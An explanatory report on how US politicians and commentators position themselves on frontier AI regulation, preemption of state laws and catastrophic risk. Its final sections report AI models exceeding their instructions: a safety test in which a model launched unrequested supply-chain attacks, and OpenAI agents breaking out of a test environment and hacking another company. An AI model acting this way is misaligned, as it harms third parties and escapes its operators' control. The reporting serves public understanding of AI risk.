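# How political actors position themselves on regulating frontier AI and catastrophic risk

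## What is in dispute, and how can positions be compared?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments discussed the subject together in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Since then politicians have argued over whether the models could cause a catastrophe, whether the state should act on that risk, and how strict its rules for the companies should be. Much of the argument takes place in the United States, where by December 2026 several states had passed safety laws for frontier AI but Congress had passed no comprehensive law. Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026)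 report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death, very large economic damage or a loss of human control. The term excludes everyday harms such as fraud or biased hiring software, however serious. Politicians mostly cite three routes to catastrophe. In a cyberattack, a model finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, and banks, hospitals or power grids stop working. In a biological attack, a model gives expert help to someone who could not otherwise make or release a pathogen. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who run it, and they cannot stop it.

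How bad an event must be to count is less settled. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Rozen reported for Reuters that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." A senator worried about an expensive hack and a researcher worried about extinction can both speak of catastrophic risk, but the senator may want far less done about it.

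### Three separate questions

Any position on frontier AI includes answers, sometimes implicit, to three questions: whether catastrophic risk is real and near, who should act on it (firms, American states, the national government or international bodies), and how binding that action should be.

People disagree about whether the risk is real, when it might arrive, and what to do while the evidence is thin. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Two ministers can therefore accept the same evidence but disagree about which mistake would be worse.

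Political actors also disagree about who should act. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and give the federal government the catastrophic risks that cross state lines, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House said that states should not regulate AI development at all, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but should keep their general child-protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants to stop systems that people cannot fully control "at home and around the world", according to his office.

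A political actor's position on one question does not determine its position on the others. On 13 May 2026, 35 members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to the National Cyber Director about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In the letter, published by Rep. Latta's office (2026), the members warned that models might acquire new abilities in cyberattack, in research relevant to biological and nuclear weapons, and in AI research itself before federal agencies had time to adjust. They asked for a plan to coordinate repairs, a process for noticing sudden jumps in capability, and a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give vetted defenders early access. Although they took the risk seriously, they did not ask for a new legal duty on developers.

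Other lawmakers want binding rules for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* describes a bill from Senator Jon Husted, a Republican, that would make companion chatbots verify their users' ages, and one from Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, against algorithmic discrimination. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Landsman that would make data centers pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. A lawmaker who dismisses catastrophic risk could vote for all of these. Voters' motives in the November 2026 election are similarly hard to separate. Crowell & Moring reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the figure combines the two issues,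 it doesn't show how many of those voters were worried about a catastrophe rather than their electricity bills.

### The ladder of instruments

The possible answers on how binding the action should be form a rough ladder, from the weakest instrument to the strongest.

| Instrument | What a developer has to do |
|---|---|
| No new rules | Obey the general law, as any firm does |
| Voluntary commitments | Nothing by law; the company makes promises and may change them |
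| Voluntary pre-release review | Nothing by law; a company that agrees lets government testers try a model before the public can use it |
| Published safety plans | Write down how it will find and limit catastrophic risks, publish the plan and follow it |
| Incident reporting | Tell the authorities within a fixed time when its system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm |
| Third-party audit | Open its records to an outside body that checks whether it follows its safety rules |
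| Emergency stop powers | Restrict or shut down a model when an official orders it |
| Licensing | Obtain permission before it trains or releases a model |
| Pause or ban | Stop, either until a date or condition arrives or for good |

A position can fall below the bottom of the scale if it would loosen existing rules. For example, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 that would let AI companies seek ten-year waivers from existing federal regulations.

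Companies and the federal government are already active on the voluntary rungs of the ladder. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Roll Call reported that President Trump signed an executive order around the start of June 2026 to establish voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. But companies can decline to take part in voluntary schemes. The same test would rank far higher on the ladder if the law required it, a possibility that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona raised in his 2025 plan.

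California's legislators replaced voluntary promises with legal duties because, as they wrote in SB 53, the major developers already published frameworks but their reporting was not consistent or sufficient across the industry. A large developer there must now follow its own framework, publish and justify any material change within 30 days, and make no materially false statements about its compliance. The company still chooses the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. An analysis for the California Assembly fairly called the approach "very light-touch".

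Two politicians who both "support incident reporting" may mean laws that cover quite different events. California requires incidents to be reported within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours where people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it counts the theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, a cross-party federal bill, from Rep. Trahan's office gives a definition without that condition.

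Audits vary in a similar way. An auditor may check only whether a company follows its plan, in which case a weak plan can pass, or may judge whether the plan is good enough. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, told the panel Keith covered that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. Fiefia raised the conflict of interest in companies choosing and paying their own auditors.

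Emergency stop powers restrict developers severely but seldom, and a developer might never receive a stop order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary determination and 90 days on a final one, and would have to justify the order at a hearing. A separate bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the government order a rogue model shut down (Rep. Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

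Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which has to satisfy the government before it may proceed. Not every licensing proposal applies to developers, however. The FRONTIER Act would license the auditors and leave developers free to train without a permit. The most restrictive proposal is the bill that Sanders announced in September 2026, which would permanently ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and pause advanced AI development. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

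The order is approximate. A law can combine several rungs, and a strict audit with heavy fines may constrain a company more than a loosely worded ban.

### Compute thresholds and preemption

A law has to specify which companies its duties apply to. Most frontier proposals in the United States use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rules apply to a model's developer. The threshold is usually 10^26 operations. California counts the first training run and any later fine-tuning, and it imposes the heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

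The threshold is practical because a company can estimate its computation before training starts and so learn in advance whether the law will apply. But computation measures the effort that goes into training a model and is only an indirect measure of its danger. California's legislators conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A politician can also accept every duty on the ladder but set the threshold so high that the duties apply to almost no one.

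Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. Congress can write it into a statute, or courts can infer it from the statute's structure and purpose, as Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) explain in *Federal Preemption*.

Suppose a federal law gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while State A's stricter law allows only 5 and State B's weaker law allows 30. If the federal law preempts both, the deadline is 15 days everywhere. Lawyers call this a ceiling because no state may demand more. Floor preemption overrides only the weaker law, so developers get 5 days in State A and 15 in State B. ChangeLab Solutions gives the federal Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since states may set tougher pollution standards than the federal one but not looser ones. A moratorium on state laws forbids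 states to make or enforce AI rules for a fixed number of years. If Congress enacted one without a federal reporting duty, developers would face no deadline in either state.

Statutes are harder to rank than deadlines. If State B gave developers 30 days but made them publish the report, its law could be considered either weaker or stricter. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide, now that Representative Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, has proposed converting the act's preemption clause into a floor that state laws could exceed.

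The general arguments are old. Adkins and colleagues write that supporters of broad preemption cite uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies, while opponents cite policy experiments in the states and closer democratic control. The speed of change in AI gives opponents another argument, because a federal law may be stricter than any current state law and still block what a state would have passed next year. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of a proposed three-year freeze. Schruers replied for the industry that conflicting state requirements burden smaller businesses most, and that some might withdraw from a state.

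### Placing a statement

Three invented statements show how the questions work in practice. The first comes from a senator:

> "These models will soon be able to break into any hospital in the country. The engineers who build them understand that better than any agency does, and I won't bury them in paperwork."

The senator thinks the risk real and near, by way of cyberattack. The firms should act, and nothing above voluntary commitments is acceptable. Now a governor:

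> "I lose sleep over chatbots that talk to twelve-year-olds and what the new data center has done to power bills, not over robot armies. If Congress won't pass a law, we will."

She doubts catastrophic risk, wants the state to act and wants a binding law. But the law would concern children and electricity. On frontier AI she has offered nothing above the bottom rung, even though a newspaper could truthfully call her a supporter of AI regulation. Last, a candidate for the House:

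> "America needs strong guardrails on AI, and one national rulebook instead of fifty."

In the speech, the candidate specifies only that the national government should act. The candidate has not mentioned catastrophe, and "strong guardrails" could mean licensing or a voluntary code. The single rulebook might even be a moratorium on state laws with few national rules to replace them. Placing this candidate requires evidence from outside the speech.

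### What counts as evidence of a position

Votes, bills, spending, lobbying and speech are all evidence of a political actor's position, but speech requires the least commitment. A politician can call AI dangerous without backing a particular policy, and can drop the subject a month later with little consequence. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a hearing at which Representative Dusty Johnson said he suspected that the testimony had badly frightened many of his colleagues. His remark gives some indication of how he views the risk, but not of who he thinks should act or how.

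Senator Cruz's position is harder to classify. In September 2026 he said on television that he was drafting legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. A year earlier he had sought a moratorium on state AI laws and argued for a "light" regulatory touch. He may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted a mild federal law that would displace stricter state ones. His listeners could not tell, because no text was public at the time.

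A bill is better evidence because its text specifies the regulatory instrument, the threshold and the treatment of state law, but bills are easy to introduce. Eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Votes force legislators to choose yes or no, but some are too lopsided to show how legislators' positions differ. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and Cruz, whose provision it was, remained interested in a moratorium afterwards.

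Lobbying and spending often reveal more, because they target a particular text and use up money or goodwill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on safety plans and incident reports by Fiefia, a legislator of the administration's own party. The letter alone does not establish whether the White House objected to safety plans or to a state imposing them, though the March framework suggests that state involvement mattered a good deal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose preemption.

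Joint letters require particular caution because they record only what all the signers could accept when they signed. Lieu, Moran and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, were among the 35 members who signed the letter on Mythos in May 2026. Lieu and Moran introduced their shutdown bill in July, and Khanna later co-sponsored the ban on superintelligence. The letter doesn't show whether they already held those views in May or came to them over the summer.

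## Why do some oppose any AI regulation?

Politicians and journalists often describe three different groups as opponents of AI regulation. One group opposes every rule written specifically for AI. Another opposes only US state rules and would let Congress set national ones. The third would regulate how people use AI but not how companies develop it.

Outright opposition to all AI-specific rules is rare. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, came close in a June 2023 essay. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted large companies and startups to build AI aggressively and without government interference, though he also wanted governments to work with the private sector on managing risks. Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes the fullest scholarly case. *Law Proofing the Future* offers "a defense of doing less" and argues that "however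 fast technology may move, the law must not chase it." But he still accepts new law if it is "rare, modest, and general".

Opposition to state rules is far more common than opposition to all regulation. In January 2026 a coalition urged Congress to temporarily override certain state AI laws "while a durable national framework is developed" (Americans for Prosperity, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). Schruers of the trade group CCIA told the December panel that Keith covered, "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective." He and the other panelists agreed that AI needs more oversight. But until Congress passes a law of its own, a ban on state rules leaves frontier developers as free from regulation as Andreessen or Dickinson would leave them.

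The third position is that the law should govern how people use AI, not how companies develop it. If someone uses a model to defraud pensioners, the police should pursue the fraudster and leave the developer alone. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes this as a frequent suggestion in policy debates and finds two faults in it. First, an AI agent might soon commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, and the police would have to chase each one while the developer had little duty to prevent the next. Second, rules on use can burden more firms than rules on development. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but Colorado's 2024 AI law and parts of the EU's AI Act require paperwork in advance from ordinary businesses that deploy AI.

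### The race with China

President Trump cited competition with China in November 2025, when he called for one federal standard in place of fifty state regimes. "If we don't, then China will easily catch us in the AI race," he wrote, as CFO Dive reported. Even people who accept the risks can argue that if the leading country slows down and a less careful rival overtakes it, the rival will build the same dangerous systems a little later.

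The argument that regulation threatens the US lead over China delayed even a voluntary scheme in May 2026. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes a draft order under which companies could share models with the government for up to 90 days before release, with no penalties or licensing. Trump called off the signing after objections from Silicon Valley, saying the order "gets in the way of — you know, we're leading China." Within weeks, he signed an order on voluntary reviews.

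Critics reply that China itself regulates AI. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, points out that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and has caught up regardless. It adds that those who invoke China seldom estimate what compliance would cost, and that the cost is trivial for trillion-dollar companies. China's example shows that a country can regulate AI and still advance quickly, though China might have moved faster without the rules. How much a rule slows development depends largely on what it requires. A developer can publish a safety plan without delaying a model, but a licensing requirement could hold up a release for months.

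The same rivalry also gives the state reasons to intervene. If a Chinese lead would be dangerous, the government should keep the best chips out of China, and the Biden administration began to do so with export controls in October 2022. Ball thinks these controls worked reasonably well, but he notes that as smugglers and foreign data centers offered ways around them, officials expanded them within about two years from a narrow list of products to a framework covering large data centers and the use of frontier models worldwide. California's transparency law looks modest by comparison. Ball also warns that the controls pushed China to invest in its own chip industry, which would eventually make the controls useless.

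The same premise supports securing the models, because an American lead is worth little if a foreign intelligence service can copy the weights. Ball favors one such proposal, which would give companies faster permits for large data centers in exchange for strict cybersecurity. A politician who cites China therefore gives a reason to avoid delay at home, but not a reason to oppose chip controls or security rules.

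### Fifty sets of state rules

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). The trade group fears that a company might have to certify one version of a product for California and another for New York. It also fears that staff in different offices might be unable to use the same tool together if their states' rules conflict, and that insurers might refuse to cover a product because of liability in a single large state.

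Small firms have fewer lawyers to handle these problems. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65% of small businesses worry about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. He also cites a ten-page California privacy rule on algorithms that grew from a single line of statute and is projected to cost businesses more than half a billion dollars.

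Little of this concerns frontier AI. CCIA took its count from data last updated in July 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The Transparency Coalition, which favors regulation, found that deepfakes and chatbot safety were the most pressing subjects in the states that year, according to CFO Dive. A small company selling hiring software in a dozen states does have to deal with a patchwork of state laws, but it falls far below the compute thresholds in the frontier laws.

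The debate is also about what would replace the state laws. *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork*, by corepoints, argues that if the patchwork of state laws were an existential threat, the industry should have been willing to accept serious federal rules in exchange for uniformity. Its advocates instead opened with a ten-year ban on state regulation and offered nothing federal in return. The essay cautions, however, that views within the industry differ. At the December panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed an alternative in which Congress would match the strongest state protections in a national law and courts would settle the remaining direct conflicts under ordinary preemption doctrine.

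### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that federal preemption of the patchwork of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. The arithmetic behind his estimate is simple enough to check.

Cheaper procurement accounts for $39 billion. Wagener expects the government to spend about $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. He takes a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI, assumes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%, and multiplies the two to get a 3% saving, or $39 billion.

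The remaining $561 billion is tax revenue. Wagener starts from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. That would add about $660 billion to output in 2035. Federal receipts average 17.3% of GDP, so the Treasury would collect about $114 billion more that year. He repeats the calculation for each earlier year, with smaller gains, and adds up the results.

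The weak step in Wagener's argument is crediting the whole gain to preemption. His table compares a baseline economy with one "with federal preemption", and the difference between them is the entire gain that Penn Wharton expects from AI. That would be right only if AI added nothing to GDP while state laws remained in force, but Wagener claims just that adoption would "likely slow significantly".

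If preemption accounts for half of the gain, the tax revenue falls to about $280 billion and the total to about $320 billion. His procurement estimate assumes that uniform rules raise adoption by 20%. Applying that assumption to the tax estimate leaves about $112 billion in tax revenue, if revenue rises in proportion to adoption.

| Share of AI's tax gain credited to preemption | Tax revenue | Procurement | Total |
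|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (CCIA) | $561 billion | $39 billion | $600 billion |
| Half | $280 billion | $39 billion | about $320 billion |
| One fifth | $112 billion | $39 billion | about $151 billion |

The procurement figure stays fixed here, although it too rests on a guess about adoption. Wagener's own results have also changed a lot. In CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), published six months earlier, he put the saving at up to $269 billion. He then lowered the assumed productivity gain, which reduced the procurement saving, but switched growth forecasts, which raised the extra output over the decade from $1.2 trillion to about $3.2 trillion.

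Independent evidence gives CCIA's estimate little support. The Penn Wharton researchers, whose growth forecast CCIA used, calculated that generative AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, according to Knowledge at Wharton. CCIA expects 50 percent more than that from preemption alone. The researchers also said it was too early to project AI's effect on the budget.

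In a Yale team's model, slow AI growth barely changes federal revenue in 2030, while rapid growth adds $216 billion, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). CCIA's table lists $47 billion for 2030, so the gain from AI could be well above Wagener's assumption. But CCIA does not measure how much of that gain state laws would prevent, and Broadband Breakfast noted that the savings figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

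Businesses report obstacles to AI adoption other than regulation. In Census Bureau survey data collected between November 2025 and February 2026, firms with no plans to adopt AI most often said that it did not apply to their business. The second most common reason was not knowing enough about what AI can do, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. State rules could still slow adoption by discouraging the companies that build AI tools, and a survey of their potential customers would not measure that effect.

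### Rules written too early

Legislators who regulate a young technology have to guess how it will develop. Dickinson argues that they cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing information they would need, and that agencies struggle to correct mistakes because rulemaking has become slow and legally risky. He places concern about AI in a long history of alarm over new inventions, including the printing press, magazines and elevators. In congressional testimony, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, contrasts an American "try-first" approach with a European "regulate-first" one (Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). He says Europe treats entrepreneurs as guilty of harms that remain theoretical.

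Compute thresholds are an early example of how AI rules can become outdated. After several early laws and proposals had adopted them, developers produced "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to further training after the main run. Ball points out that many of the thresholds would have missed these models, which were plainly at the frontier. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold may also catch small firms that lack the staff to comply.

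Trial and error, however, requires that society can recover from the error. A legislature that ignored the panic over magazines could have changed its mind a decade later, but a law passed after an engineered pandemic would come too late to prevent the harm. The weight of this reply depends on how likely one thinks such an event is, and many who would rather wait also doubt the risk.

Legislators can also write rules that stay relevant for longer. Ball would regulate companies rather than models, because companies change less often, and would cover their research practices and internal use of AI as well as their products. SB 53 is similarly flexible because it relies on each developer's own safety framework, but this lets the developer decide how demanding the framework is.

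### Existing law

Dickinson writes that "fraud is still fraud" and that the general law already compensates injuries and punishes crimes. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* gives the example of hiring, where civil rights law already forbids discrimination whether a manager or an algorithm makes the choice. The center makes an exception for problems on the scale of existential risk, which it would leave to Congress.

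The appeal to existing law is a little awkward for hacking, because the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, itself regulates a particular technology. Dickinson uses it as a case study in the dangers of such laws.

A larger difficulty is that liability applies after the harm has occurred. The threat of a lawsuit can make a developer careful, but a company can't lose more than it is worth, and a catastrophe could cost far more than that. Ball shares Dickinson's distrust of a central regulator but is much less confident in the courts. He notes that roughly half of the money awarded in injury cases reaches the victims. Juries award very different sums for similar harms, and plaintiffs tend to sue the richest company in the chain even if another was more at fault. Liability also depends on whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and it is hard to say which misuses of a general-purpose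 intelligence would be unforeseeable.

The case against AI-specific rules also depends on existing law remaining in force. The Alliance for the Future (2025) supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws on the understanding that it would preserve technology-neutral protections. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, argues instead that the moratorium's wording was so broad that it would block lawsuits for fraud or wrongful death whenever an AI system was involved. If so, the moratorium would remove the remedies that were supposed to make new rules unnecessary.

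### The charge of regulatory capture

Lee reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Andreessen had made a more general charge two years earlier, saying on a podcast that big companies "basically want a government-protected cartel" in which nobody can enter the AI business without "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" (Fortune (2023)).

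The economic reasoning behind this is respectable. A compliance department takes a small share of a large company's revenue but may use up all of a startup's money. Incumbents also know more about the technology than any official does, so regulators come to rely on them. Frequent contact can produce this reliance without any corruption. Dickinson adds that a skewed rule benefits a few firms, which have strong reason to lobby for it, while its costs are spread so thinly across the public that people hardly notice.

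The charge of regulatory capture does not fully answer Anthropic's warnings, because a company can profit from a warning that is true. Whether rules would shut out competitors depends on how legislators draft them. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues, so it does little to keep out startups. Requiring every developer to have a license would be a much greater barrier. Ball, who takes capture seriously, observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades.

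Firms can also capture policy by weakening it. According to Lee, Sacks himself relayed Silicon Valley's objections to the draft order of May 2026 by phone, hours before the planned signing. If private influence over the rules is evidence of capture, that call counts as well as Anthropic's advocacy, even if the companies were right about the order.

### Censorship

Fortune's *Don't let the thought police suppress A.I* (2023) quotes Andreessen's 2023 essay in its headline. As people come to learn about the world through AI models, an official with power over the models gains some power over what people read. If a company needs permission to release its next model, the official may be able to change its chatbot's answers on immigration with a hint, without banning any opinion. Dickinson's concern about selective enforcement is similar, since an agency with broad discretion can pursue firms disliked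 by the politicians who oversee it.

The danger grows with the discretion that a law gives to officials. Licensing and emergency stop powers pose a considerable danger, while a duty to report the theft of model weights poses only a slight one. Narrow definitions of catastrophe, a requirement of proof at a hearing, and court review would all limit the danger. Some conservatives also see the companies as a censorship threat. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed preemption in November 2025 partly because it would stop states from protecting political speech online, and he called preemption "a subsidy to Big Tech".

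### Private governance in place of a central regulator

Ball's proposal grows out of a broader objection to concentrated power. He expects AI to threaten the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, which are among the best-organized interests in American politics. A single agency with authority over AI would give them one place to lobby for rules such as a requirement that a licensed professional review a model's work. He also doubts that Congress would fund such an agency properly. The office that enforces the chip export controls has support from both parties but still runs on outdated computer systems.

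He would have a legislature create a commission mainly to license private regulators. Each regulator writes its own safety and security standards, and a developer may choose a regulator or stay out altogether. The regulator audits its members every year and certifies those that comply. A certified developer gains protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. It loses that protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it remains liable for its own use of a model, for example if a system escapes from an internal test and defrauds strangers.

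Competition among regulators is supposed to keep standards efficient, but it could also draw developers to the most lenient one. Under Ball's proposal, if a developer chooses a lax regulator and its model causes serious harm, the commission can revoke that regulator's license. Every developer the regulator oversees then loses its legal protection, so developers have a reason to avoid a regulator they know to be careless.

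The weak point is that the commission might not use this power. If most of the industry had joined one regulator, revocation would immediately expose all of those companies to lawsuits, so officials might hesitate. Ball concedes that revocation is a blunt instrument. He also recognizes that private regulators would recruit from the companies they oversee, and suggests rules on divestment and a limit on the share of staff from industry. Sacks might be suspicious of the idea's origins, since Ball drew heavily on a paper by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

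A voluntary system also needs an incentive large enough to attract the developers whose models pose the greatest risk. Full protection from misuse claims is a strong incentive, but it would leave the victims of a catastrophe with no one to sue who could pay them. Ball therefore accepts that lawmakers might limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. The protection would then not cover an event that met California's $1 billion test for property damage, and a developer worried mainly about lawsuits on that scale would have little reason to join.

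## Why do some dismiss catastrophic risk?

Many opponents of AI rules also doubt the danger that the rules address, for different reasons. Some deny that current methods could ever produce a system capable of catastrophe, while others expect the effects of AI to arrive slowly enough for society to adapt. Some question the motives or priorities of the people who warn of it. Others accept that there is some danger but think delay is more dangerous. Evidence about one of these views may not bear on the others. For example, proof that a chief executive exaggerates to attract investors would not show how fast AI systems are improving.

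### Whether current methods can produce a dangerous system

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks this approach cannot reach human-level intelligence. The French outlet Alliancy reported that he was still saying so in September 2026. That same month, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can, and that "simply scaling LLMs won't be nearly enough". AI companies expect their models to find the missing ideas by programming better versions of themselves, which Newport calls a warmed-over notion from the 1960s.

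The investor Roger McNamee made a blunter version of the argument to Woolf in late 2025, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. He said that a language model applies statistics to stored data and that there is "no way to get to existential risks" from that, except through mass unemployment and a revolution. But a description of how a system works sets no obvious limit on what it can do, since a chess engine only does arithmetic and still beats every human player.

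A system built with today's methods that outperformed people at nearly all intellectual work would prove LeCun and Newport wrong. Researchers disagree about how close the systems of late 2026 have come. But even people who are impressed by the technology can dismiss the danger. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like human-level general intelligence may already exist. Yet in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he calls human extinction by AI "a made-up risk" and compares it to an alien landing.

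Even if LeCun is right, his argument covers only part of catastrophic risk. A model does not need human-level intelligence to disable a hospital's computers, and the evidence on cyberattacks is now strong. In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which predates Claude Mythos, Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems could discover software flaws and write malicious code, and that criminals and state-linked groups were already using them. They were more cautious about loss of control, judging that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities but were improving at relevant skills such as working without supervision.

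A later test gave good evidence that an AI model can carry out cyberattacks and will sometimes exceed its instructions, but it did not establish whether people could have stopped the model outside a simulation. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, published results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (one that plants malicious code in software other people install) against targets outside its assignment, without being asked to. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3% of runs.

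People disagree in the same way about the real incidents of summer 2026. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* describes how OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. According to the essayist Venkatesh Rao, some people saw an early outbreak of autonomous machine civilization, while security skeptics saw badly isolated software with exposed credentials and too many privileges. Both descriptions could be accurate, because poor isolation explains how the agents got out but not why they attacked another company once they could. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, which treats loss of control as the world's most pressing problem, concedes that the incidents have caused no significant damage.

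### How fast the effects will arrive

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI may transform the economy as thoroughly as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that the change will take decades. People have to invent a method, build useful products from it, and then reorganize work around those products, which is the slowest stage. Electricity took nearly forty years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so seldom that it took up 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

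Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to filter out dangerous systems, because organizations try a new system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A system might also behave well during tests and badly later, but Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect the inside of a model and use other AI systems to detect deception.

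Customers' caution about adopting AI fails to prevent harm in two cases. First, an attacker can use AI to break into a power company that has not adopted it, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Second, AI can do harm before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did so during a test, before any customer had decided whether to trust them. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had located the risks of AI mainly in deployment rather than development. They could fairly answer that the defenses they prefer, hardened networks and better monitoring, lie outside the model, and that Hugging Face itself detected the agents' intrusion.

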